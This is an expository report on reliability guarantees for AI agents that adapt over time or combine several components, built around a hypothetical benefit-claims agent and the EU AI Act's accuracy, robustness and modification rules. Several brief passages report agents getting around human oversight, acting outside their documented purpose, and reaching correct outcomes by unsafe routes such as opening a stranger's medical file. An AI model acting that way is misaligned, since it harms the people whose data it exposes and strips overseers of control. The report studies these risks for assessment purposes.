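# Reliability guarantees for AI systems that adapt and for agents built from several components

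## What a reliability guarantee says, and why change and composition make it harder

A reliability guarantee is a claim about how often a system will fail, under what conditions of use, and with what certainty. Engineers have made such claims for decades about nuclear protection systems, flight software and railway signals. Nearly every way of supporting such a claim relies on the assumptions that the system in use is the one that was tested and that an assessor can judge it as a single piece.

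AI systems now often violate both conditions. An adaptive system's behaviour changes after testing because its learned parameters change, it stores memories, or somebody replaces one of its components. A composed system consists of several interacting components, such as models, search functions, tools, checkers and the code that joins them. AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions, tend to be both adaptive and composed.

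An imaginary public agency uses an agent to decide claims for a disability benefit. A search component, the retriever, fetches the applicable rules and the claimant's records. A deciding model, which is a large language model (LLM), reads them and grants or refuses the claim. A checker, another LLM with its own access to the rules, releases the decision or holds it for a human caseworker. The agent also stores every closed case, and the retriever can fetch similar past cases for the deciding model to follow. Each of the three components does its own job correctly on 95% of claims.

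### The parts of a guarantee

Software engineers define reliability as the probability of failure-free operation for a specified time in a specified environment. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues adapt this definition to LLMs in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). They count demands instead of hours, since an LLM acts only on request. A demand is one complete request, from input to final output or action (here, one claim). They write R(n, π) for the probability of getting through n demands without a failure, where π is the operational profile, the probability distribution of demands that the system meets in real use.

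An agent's measured reliability can depend heavily on what counts as a failure. If the components err independently and wrong documents always lead to a wrong decision, the deciding model decides correctly on 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90.3%, of claims. The checker releases 95% of the right decisions and catches 95% of the wrong ones. So 85.7% of claims leave the agent correctly decided, 0.5% leave it wrongly decided, and the other 13.8% go to a caseworker. An agency that counts only the wrong decisions it sends out as failures can call the agent 99.5% reliable. If it also counts the claims sent to a caseworker, the figure is 85.7%.

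Reliability also depends on the conditions of use. Suppose the deciding model is 95% reliable on a profile of 80% routine claims, which it gets right 98% of the time, and 20% disputed claims, which it gets right 83% of the time. If the share of disputed claims rises to half, its reliability falls to 90.5%, even though the model hasn't changed.

The number can refer to one demand or to a run of them. When demands are independent and each succeeds with probability θ, R(n, π) is θⁿ, so a component that is right on 95% of claims is right on twenty in a row only 36% of the time.

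The certainty of a guarantee is separate from the number it guarantees, though the two are easy to confuse when both are 95%. If the deciding model gets 190 of 200 test claims right, its observed success rate is 95%, but a true rate of 93% or 97% could well have produced the same result. A confidence bound accounts for this uncertainty by setting a limit, computed from the data, that lies on the stated side of the true value in at least a chosen share of repeated experiments, such as 95%.

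A guarantee for a changing system arguably also needs to include a list of the changes that would invalidate it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a reporting format that pairs a bounded, falsifiable claim with such a list. Engineers usually place claims like this inside an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system meets a stated requirement in a stated use.

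### Accuracy, robustness and reliability

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework that the US standards institute is now revising, takes its definitions from an international standard. Accuracy there is the closeness of results to the true values. Robustness is the ability to maintain performance under a variety of circumstances, and reliability the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. (The EU's AI Act turns accuracy and robustness into legal duties for some systems.)

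In work on LLMs, accuracy usually means the share of right answers on a fixed set of test questions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that such a set need not resemble real use. The deciding model above would score 90.5% on a test set with equal numbers of routine and disputed claims, but would be 95% reliable in the agency's actual work. A robust system keeps working when its inputs, surroundings or components depart from the normal case, such as when a claimant writes in fragments or a records database times out. If those cases are rare, a fragile system can still be reliable. Safety is a separate property because it depends on how much harm the failures do.

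According to *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025), industries differ more over what counts as performance than over what reliability is. For AI, performance often means whatever a benchmark tests.

Some research on agents departs further from the engineering sense of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score agents on consistency across repeated runs, robustness, predictability (chiefly, whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success) and safety, separately from the success rate. *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the work by three of them, distinguishes how often an agent fails (accuracy) from how it fails (reliability). On their consistency measure, an agent that gets the same tenth of claims wrong every time scores better than one that gets a random tenth wrong,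 although the classical definition gives both the same reliability per demand.

Guarantees need the classical definition of reliability, which is the probability that a system does its task correctly over a stated number of demands, under stated conditions of use. Rabanser and colleagues set this definition aside because it presupposes a clear notion of failure, a known operational profile and bounded operating conditions, and they argue that LLM agents currently have none of these. An agent may reach a correct outcome by an unsafe route, for example by granting the right sum after opening a stranger's medical file. It may also meet web pages and tools that nobody listed in advance. This is a serious objection, especially for general-purpose agents on the open web. But a benefits agency knows what its claims look like, and a tribunal can establish which decisions were wrong, so a probability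 of failure is still meaningful there.

### Statistical, formal and enforced guarantees

A statistical guarantee infers future behaviour from a sample of past behaviour. Many such guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the order of the data carries no information. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for monitoring deployed models, informally describes exchangeable data as data whose distribution stays the same over time. The agency's claims from January to December are exchangeable if shuffling them would not change the probability of the whole sequence. Repeated inspection can also undermine a guarantee, because an ordinary test allows for one look at a planned time, and looking daily raises the chance of a false alarm. An anytime-valid test or bound stays correct however often people inspect the data and whenever they stop.

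A formal guarantee is a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes three ingredients: a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification, and a verifier that establishes that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Such a proof can cover every input, including those no tester thought of, but it holds only to the extent that the world model is accurate. The agency could prove that its payment code never pays more than the statutory maximum, but not that the deciding model reads medical reports correctly, because nobody has defined a correct reading mathematically.

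*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that guarantees can cover only some modules of a system, and lists methods for building systems from smaller verified components. These methods commonly use contracts, which specify what a component must deliver if its inputs meet stated conditions.

An enforced guarantee comes from a separate mechanism that blocks bad outputs. If the payment code rejects any sum above the maximum, the limit holds whatever the model decides, provided that every payment passes through that code. The drawback is that blocked work goes undone. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues mention systems that are safe but unreliable because they fail often, though harmlessly by design. The guarantee is also only as reliable as the mechanism that enforces it. A fixed limit in code is close to certain, but the LLM checker is right on 95% of claims,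 so any guarantee that depends on it is statistical.

### How systems change

These guarantees assume that the system is fixed, the data are exchangeable, and the components fail independently. Change and composition can make these assumptions false.

| Kind | In the benefit-claims agent | Assumption most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Changed weights | The agency retrains the deciding model on last year's decisions | Fixed system |
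| Changed memory or context | The agent reads its own closed cases before deciding | Fixed system, exchangeable data |
| Component replaced by its supplier | The company that hosts the deciding model installs a new version | Fixed system |
| Changed environment | A new law makes more claims disputed | Exchangeable data |
| Chain | The deciding model works from what the retriever found | Independent components |
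| Redundant copies | Three deciding models vote on each claim | Independent components |
| Loop | Past decisions serve as precedents for new ones | Exchangeable data |

Retraining a model changes its weights, the numbers inside it that training sets, so the old test results describe the previous version. Inspecting the new training data may not reveal what has changed. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that models became less safe after training on data they had generated themselves, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A further round of safety training did not fully reverse the decline.

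Memory changes an agent's behaviour even when its weights stay fixed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their method to tasks that each start in a fresh session, because memory makes the outcome of one task depend on earlier ones. Testing the claims agent with an empty memory therefore gives much weaker evidence about its five-thousandth claim than about its first.

The literature on self-evolving agents sorts changes somewhat differently, by which part of itself the agent alters. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) lists the model, the context (instructions and memory), the tools and the architecture, and *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) gives nearly the same list. An agent that writes itself a new tool has in effect replaced a component, which affects the old evidence in the same way as a replacement from outside. These lists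 cover only changes an agent makes to itself, and much change comes from elsewhere.

Suppliers are one source of change. Most organisations use LLMs hosted by a supplier, which can alter the system without changing the address that customers call. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, distinguish changes to the model itself, to the system around it (standing instructions, filters, retrieval, routing) and to the interface through which users reach it. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months. None of the nine providers they examined published information that would let an outsider verify that the model in service is the one in the safety report. Even a dated version label may not show that a system is unchanged, since *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes drift in configuration under a label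 that the provider regards as unchanged.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, queried 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Their method detects shifts in output but cannot show whether new weights or new hardware caused them. Two providers would not give details and two others did not reply. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might have expected to be the most stable. OpenAI's 19 API addresses showed no change.

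Replacing a model can change its output substantially. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a fall from 52% to 10%, between March and June 2023, in the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly, and describes it as a change without a new version. Chauvin and colleagues object that the study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, which tracked ChatGPT over that period, compared explicitly different versions. The figure is therefore better evidence that such changes can be large than that they happen without notice.

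The environment can change while every component stays the same. Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. If the patients become somewhat younger, the model should still predict well, because its training data included many young people and their risk is easier to predict. If they become much older than the patients in those data, its predictions may fail. A new microbe that hits children especially hard causes a different kind of shift, because the same patient details now imply a different risk. For the agency, a rise in disputed claims is like the change in patients' ages, and a new law that changes the right answer for the same facts is like the new microbe.

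### How components combine

In a chain, each component works on the output of the one before. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable*, describe how an upstream agent can pass on a result that is wrong but well formed, which a later agent may mask, hand on, or turn into a different error. For example, a retriever may return last year's rules. Guarantees for the separate steps also do not automatically guarantee the reliability of the whole chain. Conformal prediction, for instance, gives each prediction a set of possible answers meant to contain the right one at a chosen rate, but applying it separately at each step guarantees nothing about the whole run (*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, 2026).

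Redundant copies do the same job in parallel, and a rule such as a majority vote combines their answers. If one of three copies makes a mistake, the other two can outvote it. This does not work in a common-cause failure, in which several components fail at once for a shared reason, such as the same underlying model. Copies also cannot correct an error that an earlier component passed to all of them, and Tunctürk and colleagues add that the voting rule can itself fail. The agency's checker has a similar weakness. If all of its mistakes fell on claims that the deciding model had got wrong, the agency would send out wrong decisions on 5% of claims, ten times as many as if the checker's mistakes were independent of the model's.

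In a loop, outputs return as inputs. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) studies agents that choose their next data based on earlier results, so that each input depends on everything before it. Such data are far from exchangeable, although the paper's main setting keeps the relation between an input and its right answer constant. The claims agent lacks even that constancy, because it stores its own decisions, right or wrong. Suppose it misreads one rule and refuses a claim. The refusal enters memory, the retriever returns it as a precedent for the next similar claim, and the deciding model follows it. A test on 200 claims that wiped the memory after each one might record a single failure, while the agent in service went on to refuse every similar claim.

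## What the law requires of systems that change or are built from parts

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate and robust. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that already need outside approval under EU safety law, such as many medical devices. Others are high-risk because they serve a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes recruitment, education, law enforcement and access to public benefits, so the claims agent would be high-risk. Before such a system enters the market or goes into service, its provider (usually the organisation that developed it) must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements. For benefit claims, the provider does this check without an outside body.

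These duties do not apply yet. Under the original Act, they were to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for systems in regulated products. The National Law Review reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The date for systems in regulated products is now 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

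According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Act applies to systems already in service before a cut-off date only once their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. This rule suits systems that people redesign, but it may miss agents whose behaviour changes during use. For example, if a private health insurer put an agent into service before the cut-off date and its behaviour later shifted because its memory filled up, the agent's design has arguably not changed.

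### Accuracy and robustness under Article 15

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. In the instructions for use, the provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or its surroundings. The article mentions technical redundancy, such as backup plans, as one way to achieve this. If a system continues to learn in use, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

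These requirements are much looser than a reliability guarantee. Article 15 sets no minimum success rate and does not require an operational profile or a confidence bound. It also lets the provider choose the accuracy metric, as Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The provider of the claims agent could therefore declare either 99.5% or 85.7%, depending on whether it counts claims sent to a caseworker as failures. The choice also affects robustness, which researchers often measure as the drop in accuracy between ordinary and altered inputs. That drop can look smaller on one metric than on another. The Act's annex on technical documentation narrows the choice a little by requiring separate accuracy figures for the groups of people the system is meant for, as well as an overall figure.

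What counts as "appropriate" depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. Providers may balance the Act's requirements against one another, and some risk may remain if it is acceptable. Nolte and colleagues argue that "as resilient as possible" specifies what "appropriate" means for robustness, which makes the duty stricter than it first looks. They add that providers must redetermine the appropriate level regularly. A system that never changes could therefore fall below the required level simply because better methods have become available.

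The Act does not define "consistently". Nolte and colleagues say it could mean low variance, with measurements of accuracy or robustness staying close to their average over time. They note that some variation is unavoidable and that the acceptable amount depends on the context.

Variance also ignores the order of the results, which is a further weakness for adaptive systems. Suppose the deciding model's true accuracy falls steadily from 95% to 92% over six months. The standard deviation of the six monthly figures (the square root of their variance) is about one percentage point. If the agency estimates accuracy from 200 claims a month, the monthly figures for a model that never changed would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points by chance alone. A limit loose enough to allow for that chance variation could easily miss the decline. By this measure, a steady improvement from 92% to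 95% would also be exactly as inconsistent as the decline.

The Act also doesn't define "lifecycle", and other parts of it use "lifetime". Nolte and colleagues consider whether the two words mean the same thing or whether "lifecycle" also covers design, development and decommissioning. Under both readings, Article 15 applies for the whole period of use, including to the agent's five-thousandth claim, so for an adaptive system this question matters less than the meaning of "consistently".

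The duty on feedback loops may not cover the claims agent, even though the agent clearly creates such a loop by following its own precedents. Nolte and colleagues understand the duty as applying to online learning, in which a model keeps updating its parameters. The claims agent's weights stay fixed while its memory grows. They think a fixed model can still breach the general duty in Article 15(1) if a feedback loop damages its accuracy. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents under EU Law*, read "adaptiveness after deployment", in the Act's definition of an AI system, as including accumulated memory. If a court read "continue to learn", the phrase used in the feedback loop duty, in the same way, that duty would cover the claims agent.

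### Parts and wholes

The Act regulates AI systems, whereas much of the research on robustness is about individual models. Nolte and colleagues conclude that Article 15 requires the provider to assess each component and then combine the results into an assessment of the system. They infer this mainly from the article's paragraph on cybersecurity, which lists training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model itself as things that protective measures may cover.

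That is a narrow basis for a rule about accuracy, since the duties in the article's opening paragraph apply to the system. The component results also may not determine the system's reliability, because how often the claims agent decides wrongly depends on whether its components' mistakes coincide. Nolte and colleagues do mention interdependencies as a challenge for any formal description of the evaluation.

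Whether a system is high-risk is a separate question, and under the Commission's draft guidelines the answer depends on the system as a whole. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal commentary, the guidelines treat several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, or if they are agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A supplier therefore could not take the claims agent out of the high-risk category by splitting it into a retriever, a deciding model and a checker, or by adding a human caseworker. The rule does not specify how to test the combination.

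### When a changed system counts as new

A high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Anyone other than the provider who makes such a change takes over the provider's duties, so an agency that alters an agent it has bought can become legally responsible for the whole agent.

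Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the risk assessment. Because changes in performance must also be determined at the initial assessment, a provider that records that its agent will store closed cases must also establish how far the agent's accuracy may change as a result.

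The idea of a substantial modification comes from older EU product law. The Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook to that law which dates from 2022 in its current version, contains a test for software. An update makes a product new if it meets three conditions:

- it changes the product's original functions, type or performance in a way that the initial risk assessment did not anticipate;
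- it changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk;
- somebody makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

Updates that do not affect compliance can count as maintenance. Even after a substantial modification, the manufacturer does not have to repeat tests of aspects that the change does not affect. In a system built from several components, those aspects can be hard to identify. For example, a new decision-making model makes different mistakes, and an unchanged checker may be worse at catching them.

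Schnurr works through borderline changes to a recruitment tool, and similar cases arise for the claims agent.

| Change | Probable status | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| The agency retrains the deciding model each year on recent claims | Routine, if planned | Whether accuracy for any group of claimants leaves the assessed range |
| The supplier installs a new version of the deciding model | Unclear | Whether the initial assessment anticipated such a replacement and its effect on accuracy |
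| The agency lets the checker release more decisions | Unclear | Whether the assessment covered the new setting |
| The agency extends the agent to housing benefit | Unclear | How far a purpose can widen within one entry in Annex III |
| The police use the agent to weigh evidence in fraud cases | Substantial | The purpose has moved to a different entry in Annex III |

The initial assessment strongly affects all of these answers. Schnurr describes its breadth as a strategic choice for the provider, because a broad assessment leaves fewer later changes unforeseen. It also requires more evidence at the start, since the provider has to assess every variant it wants to cover.

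According to Schnurr, the Act contains few rules on how companies in the supply chain should notify one another of modifications. But Article 25(4) requires a provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Abraham and Bucknall found that model suppliers often change hosted models without publishing anything an outsider could verify, so whether a provider gets advance notice of a new version will probably depend on the terms of that agreement.

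The law is also unclear about trials of new versions. Suppliers commonly give a random share of users an updated version and compare its results with those of the current one. Schnurr notes that the law might class such a trial as research on a future product, which is largely exempt, or as deployment of a modified system, which could require a new assessment.

Many small updates can also add up to a large change. Schnurr suggests that regulators might periodically reassess whether a series of minor updates has amounted to a substantial modification, though he is wary of the extra burden and generally wants routine updates to stay outside the regime. (His paper belongs to a series from the think tank CERRE that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.)

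General-purpose agents have no initial high-risk assessment to serve as a baseline. Schnurr imagines a company that gives all its staff a general assistant, which the personnel department then uses to compare job candidates. It is unclear whether this makes the company the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. The European Commission's draft guidelines put some of the burden on the original supplier. If the supplier's manuals, contracts and marketing present a system as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses.

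The rules on modification fit composed systems worst. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital links four AI systems from different vendors, each with its own conformity assessment. System A scores a patient's surgical risk. System B uses the score to advise on anaesthetic doses, and system C uses it to set the threshold for warnings on the ward. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds. A's vendor recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The vendor declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But a high score now means something slightly different, and B and C may be working outside the range of inputs on which their vendors validated them. The improvement to A can therefore make C's warnings less reliable. Schnurr finds it unclear where the modification is located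 in such a case and who is responsible for it.

### Do agents that drift break the law?

Nannini and colleagues divide changes in an agent during use into anticipated adaptation, continued learning and emergent drift. Anticipated adaptation includes choosing tools from a documented catalogue, learning from the context of a session and retrieving documents. It is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it. Continued learning means the agent updates its weights or decision boundaries with data from use. It may count as a substantial modification unless the initial assessment covered it. In emergent drift, which is the hardest to handle, an agent may discover new uses for its tools, act outside its documented purpose, find ways around human oversight, or build up a memory across sessions that gradually changes how it works.

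The claims agent does not fit neatly into this scheme. Looking up the rules is anticipated adaptation, while learning from a growing store of past cases looks like emergent drift, yet the same retriever does both and the provider designed both. The provider did not foresee that one wrong refusal would become a precedent for others. Whether the behaviour was anticipated therefore depends on whether one considers the mechanism or its results, and Article 43(4) supports considering the results because it refers to performance.

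Nannini and colleagues argue that the Blue Guide test is also poorly suited to drift. The test is meant for separate events, such as a firmware update, but drift is continuous. The agent may have left the range that the risk assessment covered without anyone noticing, and nobody supplies the product again when its behaviour shifts. They consider this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

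They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently be sold in the EU. A provider has to show that its agent still behaves within the limits of its conformity assessment. To do that, the provider must distinguish drift from ordinary random variation, which in their view requires versioned records of the agent's tools, memory and policies. Without these records, the provider cannot show that the agent meets the AI Act's requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring after sale.

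The conclusion is wrong about the present. When Nannini and colleagues published their paper in April 2026, the duties for Annex III systems were almost four months from taking effect. They have since been postponed and are now about a year away. Until they take effect, Article 15 does not prevent anyone from selling such an agent.

A deeper problem with the word "untraceable" is that a provider can measure the results of drift without tracing its causes. Suppose caseworkers re-decide a random sample of the agency's closed claims every month. If the error rate stays at the declared level, overall and for each group of claimants, the agency has evidence of consistent performance, even if nobody can say which stored case influenced which decision. A change in behaviour also counts as a substantial modification only if it affects compliance or the system's purpose. On this view, much unexplained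 drift would be lawful.

A provider could also make a weaker argument from the state of the art, which limits how much resilience the Act requires. Nannini and colleagues report that no validated methods yet exist for evaluating drift in multi-agent systems, and it would be odd for the law to require a measurement that nobody can make. The argument is weaker because the provider chose to build an agent that drifts. The agency could avoid much of the problem by wiping the memory after every claim or storing only decisions that a caseworker has confirmed.

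Sampling can also miss rare errors. If an error affects one claim in a thousand, a sample of 200 claims has an 82% chance of containing no example of it. Good results on a sample also would not satisfy the separate duty to keep logs that let people trace what the system did. So the conclusion probably still holds in a narrower form. Once the duties apply, a provider that cannot detect drift in its agent's results will be unable to show that the agent complies with Article 15. A provider that can detect drift but not explain it has a reasonable case on accuracy and a weaker one on logging and human oversight.

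### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

US regulators have a more developed procedure for changes that a manufacturer plans in advance. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medical devices that use AI, recommends a three-part plan. The manufacturer describes the modifications it intends to make, explains how it will develop, validate and install them, and assesses their impact. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to market the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each.

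The plan for a device that predicts sepsis, for example, might provide for retraining every six months on recent patients, with the same inputs. The manufacturer would test each new version on patients from every participating hospital and install it only if it missed no more cases than the version in use. Such updates would need no further submission.

This plan would not cover using the device on children, adding a new blood test as an input, or releasing a retrained version that failed the planned test. Changes outside a plan come under the ordinary rules. Many devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, by being substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The regulations require a new submission for these devices if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in intended use.

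The US plan resembles the EU's exception for changes determined in advance, but an outside body examines the plan before the device goes on sale. In the EU, the provider of most Annex III systems sets the limits of future change and judges whether they are adequate. The US guidance also covers the method of validation in more detail, whereas Article 43(4) requires only that the provider determine the changes in advance and document them.

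Both approaches suit scheduled retraining better than they suit an agent whose memory grows with every claim, because nobody can describe in advance what the stored cases will contain. A plan for one device may also not cover the effects on other systems that use its output. In Schnurr's hospital, an update within a declared plan took the other systems outside their validated range.

### Missing standards and guidelines

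Providers would normally learn what "appropriate" and "consistently" mean in practice from harmonised standards, which are technical specifications accepted by the European Commission. A provider that follows them gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume its system meets the corresponding legal requirements. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy and robustness among the areas for which it has requested standards from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. Nolte and colleagues give the original deadline as 30 April 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. According to Nannini and colleagues, these included publishing six of the most delayed drafts directly after a successful vote at the public enquiry stage, with a target of the last quarter of 2026.

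Work on the standard for accuracy and robustness has since started over. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project notice from the German standards institute, shows that prEN 18229-2 began in May 2025 as a draft standard on accuracy and robustness. By July 2026 its subject had changed to transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists it under that subject between Part 1 on logging and Part 3 on human oversight, with no part on accuracy or robustness. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* also lists Part 2 as covering transparency.

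Accuracy (Part 4) and robustness (Part 5) now have separate standards projects. DIN's notices give 4 August 2026 as the start date for both, and neither notice listed a draft in late August. StandICT.eu describes Part 4 as not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set fixed accuracy levels for particular uses.

In mid-November DIN still listed prEN 18229-2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", with a draft dated January 2027, although the abstract describes a document about transparency. Anyone who orders that draft for guidance on Article 15 will probably receive the wrong standard.

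CEN-CENELEC adopted a related standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, on 12 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system*). It covers how a provider organises its work, so it cannot replace a standard for measuring accuracy.

Little time remains to publish the standards on accuracy and robustness. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a related EU law on the security of digital products, Nannini and colleagues expect a delay of 6 to 12 months between the publication of a standard and the presumption of conformity. If the same delay applies here, Parts 4 and 5 would have to be published between December 2026 and June 2027 to be of use when the Annex III duties begin. Providers can comply without harmonised standards, but they must then show directly that they meet the general wording of Article 15.

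The European Commission has not yet issued guidelines that address this gap. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only the classification of high-risk systems, though it has promised later ones on the requirements themselves and on responsibilities along the supply chain. In June, Schnurr described guidelines on substantial modification as still in preparation, and none appear to have come out by early December. In early 2026, Nannini and colleagues found no guidance from the EU's AI Office specifically on agents. The closest thing since then is the draft rule that classifies linked systems as a single system.

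Schnurr recommends listing which changes count as substantial and which do not, and points to the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act as a model. Under that draft, whether a software update is substantial depends on factors such as whether it opens new routes of attack or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The draft includes worked examples of updates that are substantial and updates that are not.

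## How much testing supports a reliability claim

Article 15 leaves it to providers to show that a system is accurate enough, and most of their evidence will come from tests. A score of 95% can support a strong or weak claim, depending on how many different tasks the test contained, how the tester chose them, and whether the system would succeed at the same tasks again.

### Succeeding on every try

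An LLM agent can complete a task on one run and fail at the same task on the next. Part of this variation comes from deliberate randomness in how the model picks its words, which developers control through a setting called temperature. Some variation remains at temperature zero because of rounding in the hardware and the way servers batch requests. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested twelve configurations of coding agents ten times each on 500 software repair tasks, for 60,000 runs in total. Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A published improvement of two or three points may therefore be noise.

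An average score also hides whether an agent always fails at certain tasks or occasionally fails at all of them. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, introduced a measure called pass^k to tell these apart. It is the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task on all of k independent tries, averaged across tasks. If the agent succeeds at task i with probability θᵢ, it succeeds k times in a row with probability θᵢᵏ, and pass^k is the average of these powers. (The similar-looking pass@k is the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds.)

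An agent's pass^8 is the chance that it succeeds on all eight independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. This is at least as large as its average success rate raised to the eighth power, and the gap grows as success becomes more unevenly spread across tasks. Three agents that each succeed 90% of the time can therefore have very different values of pass^8.

| How the 90% average arises | Same task, eight tries | Eight different tasks, one try each |
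|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 43% | 43% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed 80% of the time | 58% | 43% |
| Nine tasks in ten always succeed, one in ten never does | 90% | 43% |

The last column is the same throughout because a random new task succeeds with the average probability, 90%, whatever the spread. This column corresponds to R(n, π), the reliability over n demands from real use. Eight successive claims at the benefits agency normally come from eight different people, so the agency's reliability depends on the average. A high pass^8 means instead that a claimant who won would probably also have won on another day.

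Real agents fall somewhere between the first and last rows. Bjarnason and colleagues found that an agent using the model Devstral-2 succeeded 63.5% of the time on a single try and 49.1% of the time on five tries in a row. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been about 10%. Many of its failures must therefore be on tasks that it nearly always gets wrong, which makes it easier for a developer to find something to fix.

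*τ-bench* estimates pass^k for a task as the share of all possible sets of k tries that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds on seven of eight tries and k = 4, 35 of the 70 possible sets contain only successes, so the estimate is 50%. Raising 7/8 to the fourth power gives 59%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

*Bank-World* (2026), which gives agents 25 banking tasks eight times each, notes that the estimate applies to new tries only if the tries are independent and the agent's configuration stays fixed. The claims agent's tries would not be independent if it remembered its first decision while making the second. The estimate also depends on what counts as a failure. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 tries each, counts system errors, such as a failed call to the model's supplier, as failures of the agent. That is the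 right choice for a claim about a composed system, since the customer gets no result either way.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues measure agents in twelve ways, grouped under the four headings they use in place of a single probability of failure.

| Heading | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
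| | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action in similar proportions |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take their actions in a similar order |
| | Resources | How steady cost and running time are |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors, relative to normal |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded instructions |
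| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | The average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | How serious the violations are when they occur |

They applied these metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The airline part of τ-bench was cut from 50 tasks to 26 because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. It was also tested on five rewordings of each instruction and with tool faults injected with a probability of 20%. The overall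 score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. It excludes safety because an average would hide a rare but catastrophic failure.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while the overall reliability score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. Most models handled broken tools well, but rewording affected them more. Recent models estimated their overall success rate better, but on GAIA they had not become noticeably better at telling which tasks they would fail. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at identifying failures. This weakness matters to an agency that wants to send only doubtful claims to a caseworker.

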